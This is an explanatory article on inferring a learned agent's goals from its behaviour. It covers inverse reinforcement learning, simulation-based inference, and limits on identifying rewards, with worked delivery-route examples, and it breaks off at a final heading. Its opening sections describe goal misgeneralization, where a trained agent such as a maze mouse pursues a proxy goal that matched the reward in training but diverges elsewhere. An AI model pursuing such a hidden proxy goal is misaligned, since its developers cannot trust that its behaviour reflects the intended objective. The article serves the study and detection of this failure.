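# Inferring a learned agent's goals from its behaviour: simulation-based inference and inverse reinforcement learning

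## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Goal inference means working out what an agent was pursuing from a record of what it did. It is most needed for learned agents, which acquire their behaviour through training rather than from a programmer's explicit rules, because nobody can look up their goals in the code. The record typically lists the situations the agent met and the action it took in each. An observer can use it to estimate a probability distribution over possible goals, which shows which goal most likely explains the actions and how strongly the record favours that goal over the others.

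Two families of methods produce a probability distribution over an agent's possible goals. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer usually writes down how likely each action would be under each candidate goal, then infers the goal from the actions. Simulation-based inference (SBI) is a general statistical technique for models that are easy to run but hard to express as a formula. To apply it to goals, the observer simulates many artificial agents with chosen goals and trains a network to recover each agent's goal from its behaviour.

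In this work, an agent pursues a goal if it behaves as if it were trying to bring about some result, and if this description also predicts what it will do in situations that were not recorded. The agent may or may not contain an explicit statement of the goal.

### Why the training reward does not settle the question

Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a program scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. The developers wrote the scoring program, so they know which goal they rewarded, but the agent may have learned a different one that earned nearly the same score during training.

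*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which lies in the top-left corner in most training mazes. A mouse that always heads for that corner therefore collects almost all the available reward. If someone then moves the cheese, the mouse runs just as efficiently to an empty corner. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, meaning that it calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues introduced in 2022 with examples from deep reinforcement learning. The mouse can still navigate mazes well. If it bumped into walls instead, that would be an ordinary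 failure of competence, and an observer could infer little about any goal from its movements.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a good training score can fail to rule out an agent that pursues a proxy goal instead of the true one. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every way of acting that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. In a distinguishing maze, some behaviour that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true score by more than a fixed amount C. If scores run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing mazes make up a share α of the training set, an agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average training loss is at most α. If training may stop at any agent within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this agent. When the agent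 is then used where a share b of the mazes is distinguishing, its average loss can exceed b × C. For example, with α and ε both at 0.01, b at 0.9 and C at 0.5, an agent within 0.01 of the best training score can lose more than 0.45 on average in use.

The theorem shows that such an agent can exist. Whether training would find it depends on which solutions the learning method tends to produce, which the proof does not model. The same paper gives some evidence from experiments in computer-generated grid worlds, where the standard practice of training on situations drawn from a fixed distribution did produce goal misgeneralization. Training methods that search for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the optimum were more resistant, though they sometimes failed too. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in every maze, including the rare distinguishing ones. Real reward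 functions may be wrong in exactly those cases, which is another reason for a developer to doubt that the learned goal matches the written reward.

An observer trying to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour faces the same difficulty. In a non-distinguishing maze, a run that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so even a thousand more runs of the same kind will not show which one the agent is pursuing.

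### States, rewards, policies and Bayes' rule

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each step from state s, through action a, to state s′. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and in a learned agent the policy is usually a neural network. The expected return of a policy is

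V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where t counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy has a higher expected return. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Goal inference starts from actions that a policy produced and searches for a reward function that would account for them.

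The set of possible reward functions is far too large for that search, so the observer picks a family of them and labels its members with goal parameters, written θ. In one simple family, the reward is a weighted sum of objectives, such as speed, safety and cost. The observer knows the objectives but not their weights, so the weights are the goal parameters and are called utility weights.

A goal does not fix behaviour by itself, because agents make mistakes. The observer must also assume a behaviour model, a rule that turns goal parameters into action probabilities, errors included. The most common choice treats the agent as Boltzmann-rational:

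P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)).

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a in state s under the goal θ, meaning the return the agent can expect after taking that action. The constant β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it takes the best action almost every time. For any β in between, the lower an action's value, the less often the agent takes it.

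The likelihood is the probability of the whole record D under given goal parameters. If each choice depends only on the current state and on θ, the likelihood is the product of the separate action probabilities. It measures how well a goal explains the record, which is different from how probable the goal is. To get from one to the other the observer needs a prior, p(θ), a distribution that expresses how plausible each goal was before anyone looked at the behaviour. Bayes' rule combines them:

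p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D).

The posterior, p(θ | D), is the distribution over goals after the observer has taken the behaviour into account. The denominator, p(D), is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior sum to one. A narrow posterior means that few goals in the family fit the record well, given the behaviour model. The posterior does not account for the chance that the behaviour model is wrong.

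### A delivery agent with two routes

A small example makes these quantities concrete. A delivery agent chooses between a short route and a long one. In situation A the short route saves time, worth 1 unit, and the long route is safer, also worth 1 unit. The agent gives time the weight w and safety the weight 1 − w, with w somewhere between 0 and 1. The only unknown goal parameter is w. Each delivery is an MDP with a single step, so the value of an action is just its immediate reward: w for the short route and 1 − w for the long one. The difference between them is 2w − 1, and for a Boltzmann-rational agent

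P(short in A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2w − 1))), with β = 2.

Situation B differs in one respect. The short route saves no time there, perhaps because of roadworks, while the long route is still safer by 1 unit. The short route is now worth 0 and the long one 1 − w, so that

P(short in B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − w))).

| Weight on time, w | P(short) in situation A | P(short) in situation B |
|---|---|---|
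| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Even an agent that cares only about time (w = 1) takes the long route in 12% of deliveries in situation A, because β = 2 describes a fairly error-prone agent. In situation B, the same agent has no reason to prefer either route and picks each half the time. No value of w makes the short route the more likely choice in B. An agent that took it on most days there would have a goal that w can't represent, such as a liking for short routes in themselves. That goal would be a proxy like the mouse's corner, because in situation A the short route is always the faster one.

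To apply Bayes' rule, suppose only two weights are possible, 0.25 and 0.75, and the observer initially considers them equally likely. The agent makes three deliveries in situation A, taking the short route twice and then the long one. The likelihood of this record is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, about 0.144, if w is 0.75, and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, about 0.053, if w is 0.25. The posterior probability of the higher weight is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053), or 73%. Three short routes would have raised it to 95%. If the observer had begun with 90% confidence in the lower weight, three short routes would have raised the probability of the higher one to only 69%. After so few choices, the prior still influences the posterior considerably.

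### Where the two approaches come from

In the line of work that *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) draws on, IRL began with Ng and Russell (2000), who treated the observed agent as an exact maximizer of its reward. Under this assumption, a single mistake by the delivery agent can mislead the observer. One short route in situation A means that w is at least one half, and one long route means that it is at most one half. An observer who sees both must conclude that the agent weighs time and safety exactly equally, even if it took the short route on ninety-nine days out of a hundred. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008) replaced the exact maximizer with noisy choice, so an occasional long route is only some evidence against a high w.

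Random noise is still a crude model of error because it leaves out systematic mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe preference inference as Bayesian inverse planning, which combines a prior over utility functions with observed choices by inverting a model of how an agent plans. They add faults to the planning model, such as false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and infer these faults together with the preferences. Their example is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most IRL models also assume the agent is risk-neutral, and they propose a model in which the observer learns the agent's attitude to risk. A delivery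 agent might choose a longer route because the arrival time is predictable, and an observer who assumed risk neutrality could mistake this for concern about safety.

The simulation approach has less formal origins in online debates about how an AI system could learn human values. One participant proposed training the inference procedure itself on simulated agents. The steps were to draw a utility function at random from a prior, build an artificial agent that pursues it, record what the agent does, and repeat until there are enough pairs of behaviour and utility function for supervised learning. The trained procedure would then take observations of real people as input. Because people are adapted to their surroundings, the proposal also allowed for drawing environments, each with an agent partly adapted to it.

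Critics answered that such a procedure inherits the flaws of its model of the agent. It learns what goals look like in the behaviour of simulated agents, and what it learns may not apply to real people if they behave differently. The proposer thought the simulated agents need only be as complex as the system's own working model of a human. Critics replied that such agents would be too simple, since recognising an ability is often easier than reproducing it. A system can observe that people solve Sudoku puzzles without knowing how to solve one the way a human would, and it could use that observation to tell its simulated people from real ones.

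A related objection, which applies equally to IRL, is that we can check a forecast of what a person will do in the next minute by watching what they do, but we have no such test for an estimate of their values. An error in the assumed psychology could therefore go unnoticed.

Learned agents are easier to study than people in this respect, because an observer with access to the training set-up can train more of them and choose their goals. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent serves several objectives at once, have done this on a small scale. They train an agent to act on whatever utility weights they specify, generate behaviour at many settings of the weights, and fit a model that predicts the weights from the average rewards. This narrows the critics' objection to the question of whether agents that were given their goals on purpose make the same kinds of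 mistakes as an agent that picked up its goal by accident.

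## Choosing what to infer and which situations to observe

Before applying either method, an observer has to choose which goals to consider and which situations to observe the agent in. If the agent's real goal is missing from the chosen family, the posterior will concentrate on the goals in the family whose predicted behaviour is closest to the agent's. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every recorded situation, their relative probability stays at its prior value. A goal parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different behaviour, so that enough observations could in principle determine it.

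### Families of goals

The simplest family is a short list of candidate goals. For the mouse in the maze, the list might contain "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-left corner". Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate, and a few runs with the cheese outside the corner are enough to tell them apart. A list suits a developer who already suspects a particular goal. However, the probabilities add up to 100% even if the list omits the true goal, so if the mouse is actually following the left-hand wall, the cheese and corner goals would still share all the probability.

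Weights on known objectives can also represent compromises, such as an agent that puts a weight of 0.6 on time and 0.4 on safety. There are few parameters to estimate, and each has a clear meaning. But the observer must include the right objectives. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis study how people choose between payoffs for themselves and a stranger. They point out that an observer whose utility function has no term for altruism will attribute concern for others to a dislike of inequality. A stable estimate can therefore be wrong about the motive. Whether a few weights can describe a trained network's goal is an empirical question.

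The most flexible family uses a neural network as the reward function. The network takes a state and an action and outputs a number, so it can represent goals that nobody thought to list. *Fully Data-driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model* (2024) reports an encouraging result for a flexible model of one-off choices. From artificial choices, the model recovered the right terms and signs of utility functions containing squares and products of the options' features. It predicted 97.1% of the test choices, compared with 97.5% for the true utilities. But a reward network can also fit a record of behaviour by giving 1 to every action the agent took and 0 to all others, which gives no guidance about new situations.

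An observer who knows which reward the developers used can start with weights and add a term for each proxy that training might have encouraged. The observer then needs the network only for behaviour that no combination of weights can fit.

### Unknowns other than the goal

A surprising action may come from an unusual goal or from a mistake, so the observer usually has to infer something about the agent's decision-making as well, most often how noisy it is. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats the agent as Boltzmann-rational and puts a prior on both the reward function and the constant β, which yields a joint posterior over rewards and noise levels. The observer can also infer the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities, giving each its own prior.

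An observer can also misjudge an agent's goals by misjudging its planning depth, the number of steps it looks ahead. A mouse that looks three steps ahead will pass a turning that leads to cheese ten steps away, and an observer who assumes unlimited planning will conclude that it has little interest in cheese. An agent's false beliefs can mislead the observer in a similar way. A delivery agent that wrongly believes the short route is closed will take the long one whatever weight it gives to safety. Evans and colleagues therefore inferred false beliefs together with preferences.

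Each extra unknown tends to widen the posterior, because more combinations of goal and mistake fit the same record. The observer may therefore have to fix or merge some unknowns. In part of their experiment, Stanley and colleagues asked participants to predict another person's choices. The model uses a single noise parameter for both how random the participants thought that person was and how erratic their own answers were, because the series of games was too short to separate the two. Fixing an unknown narrows the posterior, but a wrong value can bias the goal estimate. Some unknowns affect behaviour only in particular situations. For example, an observer can't infer planning depth from one-step deliveries, because all the consequences arrive at once.

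### Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Some differences between reward functions never show in behaviour, even if the observer knows the behaviour model exactly and can watch forever. The table lists three especially important changes to a reward function R, where c is any constant, k is any positive number and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state.

| Change | New reward | New action values | Optimal agent | Boltzmann-rational agent, β fixed |
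|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | R + c | Q + c/(1 − γ) | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Positive rescaling | k × R | k × Q | Same behaviour | Different behaviour, unless k = 1 |
| Potential-based shaping | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Q − Φ(s) | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |

Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the value of every action equally, so it doesn't affect a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices, which depend only on differences between values. The formula in the table is for a task that never ends, but the same is true for tasks of fixed length. It isn't true if the agent can end the task early, because an extra reward at every step gives the mouse a reason to stay in the maze.

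Multiplying the reward by a positive constant k does not change which action is best, so an optimal agent behaves the same. A Boltzmann-rational agent becomes more consistent when k is above 1, as if β had grown by the same factor. An observer who knows β can therefore recover the scale of the reward, but one who must infer β learns only the product of the two. Stanley and colleagues found that weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 could predict the same behaviour as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and their fitting program often failed to converge until they added a small penalty on large weights. The penalty sets the scale by convention, as does the rule in the delivery example that the two weights sum to one.

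Potential-based shaping works because the added terms cancel over a whole run:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

The agent loses on the next step whatever potential it gained on entering a state, so only the potential of the starting state remains. (Φ must be bounded and γ below 1 if the task never ends, and Φ must be zero in the final states if it does.) Suppose Φ is higher near the top-left corner of the maze. The shaped reward then includes a bonus for steps towards the corner and a penalty for steps away from it, which looks like a preference for the corner. But a mouse that maximizes cheese plus these bonuses and penalties behaves exactly like one that maximizes cheese alone. So it is safer to compare inferred reward functions by the behaviour they lead to than by their values in each state.

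The cancellation is incomplete for an agent that looks only a few steps ahead. Such an agent counts the potential of the last state it considers but not the later loss, so the bonus might well draw it to the corner. The equivalence also requires the agent to use the same γ as the shaping formula.

Changing the environment can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. Mindermann and Armstrong explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), drawing on Amin and Singh (2016), that an observer who watches optimal agents under all possible transition dynamics can determine the reward except for shifts and rescaling. This works for rewards that depend only on the state and action. To imitate shaping, such a reward has to average Φ over the likely next states, and that average changes when the dynamics change, for example when the observer moves a wall.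 A reward that also depends on the next state can include the shaping term directly, so the ambiguity remains.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from irrationality

Mindermann and Armstrong focus mainly on an ambiguity that observing the agent in more environments cannot remove. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases, so the agent's policy is p(R). They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

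This matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred goal. Everitt and colleagues (2017) showed that for any policy a helper adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) is at least half the largest possible.

A planner that ignores its input is an artificial explanation, and a natural response is to give simple explanations a higher prior probability. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They find three degenerate pairs that are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be:

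- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only that program plus a few lines.

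They also prove that every compatible pair, including the true one, has a counterpart of similar complexity with the opposite reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back produces such a counterpart. In the delivery example, changing β from 2 to −2 and reversing every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, but the agent is now described as tending to choose what it dislikes.

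The proofs assume a programming language in which reversing a sign or finding a maximum takes little code. It remains a conjecture that any sensible account of a human is more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by arguing that such an account must specify the strength of every bias in every situation, that people disagree about what is irrational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating values from errors. These arguments may be weaker for an artificial agent with few biases. Even then, favouring simpler accounts would not rule out the counterpart with the opposite reward.

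The theorem still allows inference with further assumptions. People constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a minimal set would let an observer infer the rest from data. Some are modest, such as requiring β to be positive, which rules out an agent that favours the options it values less. Another is to restrict the reward to a family of weights on time and safety, which excludes a reward function that simply rewards whatever the agent did.

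Outside data can also help. Mindermann and Armstrong cite *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, an anonymous conference submission, as a promising attempt to learn the planner. The method either starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a systematically biased agent, or learns the planner from supervised examples. For a learned agent, these examples could come from similar agents trained on chosen rewards, provided they make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent being studied.

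### Choosing test situations

Even within a sensible family, an unhelpful choice of situations can leave the goal undetermined. In situation A of the delivery example, the short route is faster and the long one safer. In situation B, the short route has lost its time advantage. Three quite different agents behave identically in A:

| β | Weight on time, w | Short routes in A | Short routes in B |
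|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 76.9% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 76.9% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 76.9% | 50% |

Behaviour in A depends on the two unknowns only through β(2w − 1), which is 1.2 in every row. A million deliveries there would not show whether the agent is consistent and cares about both objectives, or erratic and cares only about time. Doubling both the time saved and the safety advantage would not help either, because the choices would still depend on that same expression. Situation B changes the balance between the objectives, so behaviour there depends on β(1 − w) instead. If a is the log odds of the short route in A and b is the log odds of the long route in B, then

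β = a + 2b and w = 1 − b/β.

Suppose the agent takes the short route in 40 of 100 deliveries in B. This record is about 7.5 times as probable under the first row as under the third, and more than 30,000 times as probable under the first as under the second.

Before collecting any data, the observer can work out what each candidate goal predicts in each possible situation and choose the situations where the predictions differ. Stanley and colleagues programmed artificial agents to be utilitarian, selfish or competitive and gave them eight kinds of choice. In four of the eight, all three agents chose alike, so observing those choices would not help identify an agent's goal.

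The same approach can test for a proxy goal. Suppose the delivery agent might also like short routes in themselves, so we need to infer its weights for time, safety and shortness. Situations A and B aren't enough to separate shortness from safety, because the long route is safer in both. We can add a third situation in which both routes are equally fast and equally safe, so the log odds of the short route equal β times the weight for shortness. Subtracting the log odds in B from those in the third situation gives β times the weight for safety, and subtracting the log odds in B from those in A gives β times the weight for time.

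Another option is to add choices that do not involve one of the unknowns. The simulator in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study with an application to language models, generates uncertain choices, in which agents must judge the probabilities of the outcomes themselves, and risky choices, in which those probabilities are stated. The parameters that describe the agent's beliefs therefore affect only the uncertain choices, while the remaining parameters affect both. The simulator compares four test designs using the same agents, so differences between the agents cannot explain differences between the designs.

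If a family of utilities contains redundant parameters, observing the agent in better situations cannot tell them apart. Stanley and colleagues consider a utility V₁x + V₂y, where x is the agent's own payoff and y is another person's. Adding a comparison term −α(x − y) gives (V₁ − α)x + (V₂ + α)y, so V₁ and V₂ can offset any value of α. Separate weights for being behind (envy) and being ahead (guilt) only partly solve this problem in a linear utility, although Stanley and colleagues state that they solve it. Raising the envy weight by d and lowering the guilt weight by d changes the utility by d(x − y), which V₁ and V₂ can again offset, so behaviour identifies only the sum of the two weights. Exponents on the envy and guilt terms can make the weights separately identifiable, but only weakly if the exponents are close to one.

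### Recovering the form of a utility function

The observer may also be unsure which form of utility function to use. Stanley and colleagues built 526 candidate forms by switching 17 features on or off, including altruism, separate envy and guilt terms, and exponents. Seventy-three people played games in which one player chose between two pairs of payoffs, each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. The researchers ranked the forms by the Bayesian information criterion,

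BIC = 2L + k × ln(n),

where L is the negative log-likelihood of the responses, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of responses. Lower scores are better, and the last term penalizes complexity. The winning form has seven parameters: weights on one's own payoff, the other person's payoff, envy and guilt, and three exponents.

To check the ranking against a known answer, the researchers simulated 73 agents that used the winning form, with parameters fitted to the real participants, and ranked all 526 forms on samples of different sizes. With enough games, the true form always came first. The paper gives inconsistent thresholds, more than 76 games per agent in the text and 16 in a figure caption, but the human experiment exceeded both with 120 games per person. Even with very little data, the top-ranked form had the same structure as the true form by the researchers' measure.

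This is good evidence that the procedure can find the winning form when that form is true. But all the simulated agents used that form, so the test does not show how often the procedure would wrongly choose it when another form was true, or which forms the procedure mistakes for which others. The closest substitute is a comparison on the human data, where Stanley and colleagues simplified the winning form in four ways and treated a BIC increase above 10 as decisive.

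| Simplification | Increase in BIC | What the simpler form confuses or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove altruism | about 442 | Confuses altruism with concern about relative payoffs |
| Merge envy and guilt | about 233 | Confuses dislike of being behind with dislike of being ahead |
| Use one exponent | about 193 | Misses which payoffs count more or less than proportionally |
| Fix the weight on one's own payoff at one | about 135 | Misses people who give their own payoff a negative weight |

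Without an altruism term, for example, someone who enjoys harming others would look merely competitive. Since the true form for the human data is unknown, these scores show that the simpler forms fit worse, but not that the richer form describes people's motives correctly. The richer form also didn't suit everyone, and when the researchers allowed two forms, 37 of the 73 participants were fitted better by one based on gains and losses around a payoff of 3.

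Knowing the right form did not guarantee accurate parameter estimates either. In a separate simulation with 60 games per agent, the average correlation between true and estimated parameters was 0.97 for the best one-parameter form, 0.63 for the winning seven-parameter form and 0.44 for the best nine-parameter form. In the winning form, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.86 for the weights on one's own and the other person's payoff, but only 0.39 and 0.37 for two of the exponents. From 60 games, an observer could estimate how an agent weighs the two payoffs much more accurately than how its concern grows with their size.

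## Inverse reinforcement learning: computing how likely the behaviour is under each goal

IRL uses a behaviour model to connect a family of goals to a record of behaviour. The earliest method in this section uses the record only to imitate the agent, while the later ones calculate how probable the record would be under each goal. We can compare the methods by hand on a small record. Suppose the delivery agent makes ten deliveries in situation A, where the short route saves time and the long one is safer, and takes the short route seven times.

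### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a car, the features might record whether it is in the middle lane or has just hit something. They define a policy's feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

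μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

The expected return of the policy is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are, so an apprentice can perform as well as an expert without knowing what the expert wants. The algorithm looks for such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
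3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The delivery agent collects 0.7 units of time and 0.3 units of safety per delivery. If the algorithm starts with a policy that always takes the long route, the weights that most favour the agent over that policy reward time and penalize safety. The best policy for those weights always takes the short route. No weights put the agent ahead of both policies, so the algorithm stops. An apprentice that follows the always-short policy with probability 0.7 and the always-long policy with probability 0.3 matches the agent's averages.

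The imitation succeeds, but the weights describe the goal poorly, because no agent in the chosen family dislikes safety. Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm need not recover the true reward, since their guarantee covers only the apprentice's performance. That guarantee is enough for making a car drive well, but predicting what a learned agent will do in a new situation requires knowing more about the weights.

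### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many kinds of behaviour have the same feature expectations. An agent that chooses at random each day and an agent that repeats a fixed ten-day timetable could both average seven short routes in ten. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the distribution over trajectories that matches the observed features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If the environment involves no chance, the resulting distribution is

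P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′)).

Here f(τ) is the total of each feature along trajectory τ, and θ holds the reward weights. The partition function Z(θ) adds up the exponentials for every trajectory τ′ the agent could have taken, so that the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7.

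The observer then looks for the weights that make the record most probable. If f̄ is the average of the observed feature totals, the average log-likelihood of a trajectory is θ · f̄ − log Z(θ). Its gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the fit, is

f̄ − Σ P(τ | θ) f(τ).

This is the observed feature count minus the count the model predicts. If the agent collects more of a feature than the model predicts, the observer raises that feature's weight. In a deterministic environment, this search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global.

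With equal weights on time and safety, the model predicts that the delivery agent takes the short route with probability 0.5. The observed counts are 0.7 for time and 0.3 for safety, and the expected counts are both 0.5, so the gradient is +0.2 for time and −0.2 for safety. The fit is best when the weight on time exceeds the weight on safety by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In the earlier notation, β(2w − 1) is 0.85, so w is about 0.71 if β is 2.

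Maximum-entropy IRL gives a single best estimate of the reward function. The distribution with maximum entropy is over trajectories, although the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method's aim as finding a distribution over reward functions. To get a posterior over goals, an observer must still combine the likelihood with a prior.

#### Computing the partition function

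A journey with twenty junctions and two choices at each has more than a million possible routes, so listing them all is impractical. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination. At each junction they add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue, reusing the totals already computed for later junctions. These totals give the probability of each action. A forward pass then computes how often the agent would be expected to visit each state, which gives the expected feature counts. They repeat both passes whenever the weights change.

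Even this is difficult in large or continuous environments, where *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) calls estimating Z the main computational challenge. One remedy is to sum over only a limited set of feasible trajectories, as *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does for human drivers. The estimate then depends on which trajectories are in the set. If the set omits attractive alternatives, the observer loses the evidence that the driver rejected them.

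The calculation is also harder when actions have random outcomes. To keep it manageable, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the formula by the transition probabilities and assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose one action earns 2 units for certain and another earns either 0 or 4 with equal probability, so that their expected rewards are the same. The approximate model gives the gamble a weight of about 27.8, the average of e⁰ and e⁴, and the safe action a weight of e², about 7.4. It therefore predicts that the agent will gamble 79% of the time. An observer who saw the agent choose each action equally often would have to infer distorted rewards to explain it.

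*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that the original method's handling of chance gives only approximate gradients and harms reward learning, and it provides an exact algorithm for the trajectory model. Ziebart's maximum causal entropy IRL (2010) changes the model so that the agent weighs each action by its expected value over the possible next states. The review *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists maximum causal entropy IRL among the work that addresses the original method's main theoretical drawbacks.

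The reward function can also be a neural network. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Wulfmeier and colleagues train one, using the same difference between observed and expected feature counts as the error signal.

### Bayesian IRL

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the agent's actions as evidence for updating a prior over reward functions. Their likelihood is the Boltzmann-rational model introduced earlier, applied to every recorded choice:

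p(D | R) = Πᵢ exp(β Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σₐ exp(β Q\*(sᵢ, a; R)).

The star marks the optimal action value, which assumes that the agent acts optimally after taking action a. The denominator sums over only the actions available in that state, rather than over whole trajectories.

The formula assumes that the agent is trying to maximize its reward, rather than exploring, and that its policy does not change over time or depend on earlier events. If a learned agent has a memory, the observer has to include the memory's contents in the state.

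#### The posterior for ten deliveries

Suppose the weight on time, w, can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the observer considers all three equally likely before seeing any choices. With β = 2 as before, the formula for situation A gives the probability p that the agent takes the short route under each weight. The likelihood of a particular sequence with seven short routes and three long ones is p⁷ × (1 − p)³.

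| Weight on time, w | P(short) | Likelihood of the sequence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.000016 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.000977 | 0.330 |
| 0.8 | 0.769 | 0.001964 | 0.664 |

The three likelihoods add up to about 0.002957, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. The rounded posterior probabilities sum to 0.999. All the likelihoods are small because any exact sequence of ten choices is improbable, but only their ratios affect the posterior. An observer who knew the number of short routes but not their order would multiply each likelihood by 120, the number of possible orders, and get the same posterior.

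The ten deliveries nearly rule out an agent that cares mostly about safety. But they favour the highest weight over equal weights by only two to one, so how much the agent values time is still quite uncertain.

#### Choosing a prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different tasks. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only the range of possible rewards. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero suits a task in which most states probably have negligible rewards. For a task with a definite destination, they suggest a prior that favours high and low rewards over middling ones. For adventure games in which an agent collects treasure and avoids traps, they also tried a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards.

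#### Sampling from the posterior

A table with three rows is easy to normalize, but a reward function with one number for each of 100 states has too many possible values to list. Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from one candidate reward function to another so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability.

Suppose the sampler is at w = 0.5 in the delivery example. It proposes one of the other two weights at random and compares that weight's prior times likelihood with the same product for 0.5. If it proposes 0.8, which is about twice as probable as 0.5, it moves there. If it proposes 0.2, which is only 1.7% as probable, it moves there 1.7% of the time and otherwise stays at 0.5. From 0.8, it accepts a move back to 0.5 about half the time. After many steps, it will have spent about 66% of its time at 0.8, 33% at 0.5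 and 0.5% at 0.2. The sampler compares only two candidates at a time, so the observer never has to calculate p(D).

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent. One learned its policy by reinforcement learning but stopped before the policy was optimal, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. So the Boltzmann model can still be useful when an agent's errors come from unfinished learning or short planning, at least in small random environments.

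#### Two likelihoods for the same route

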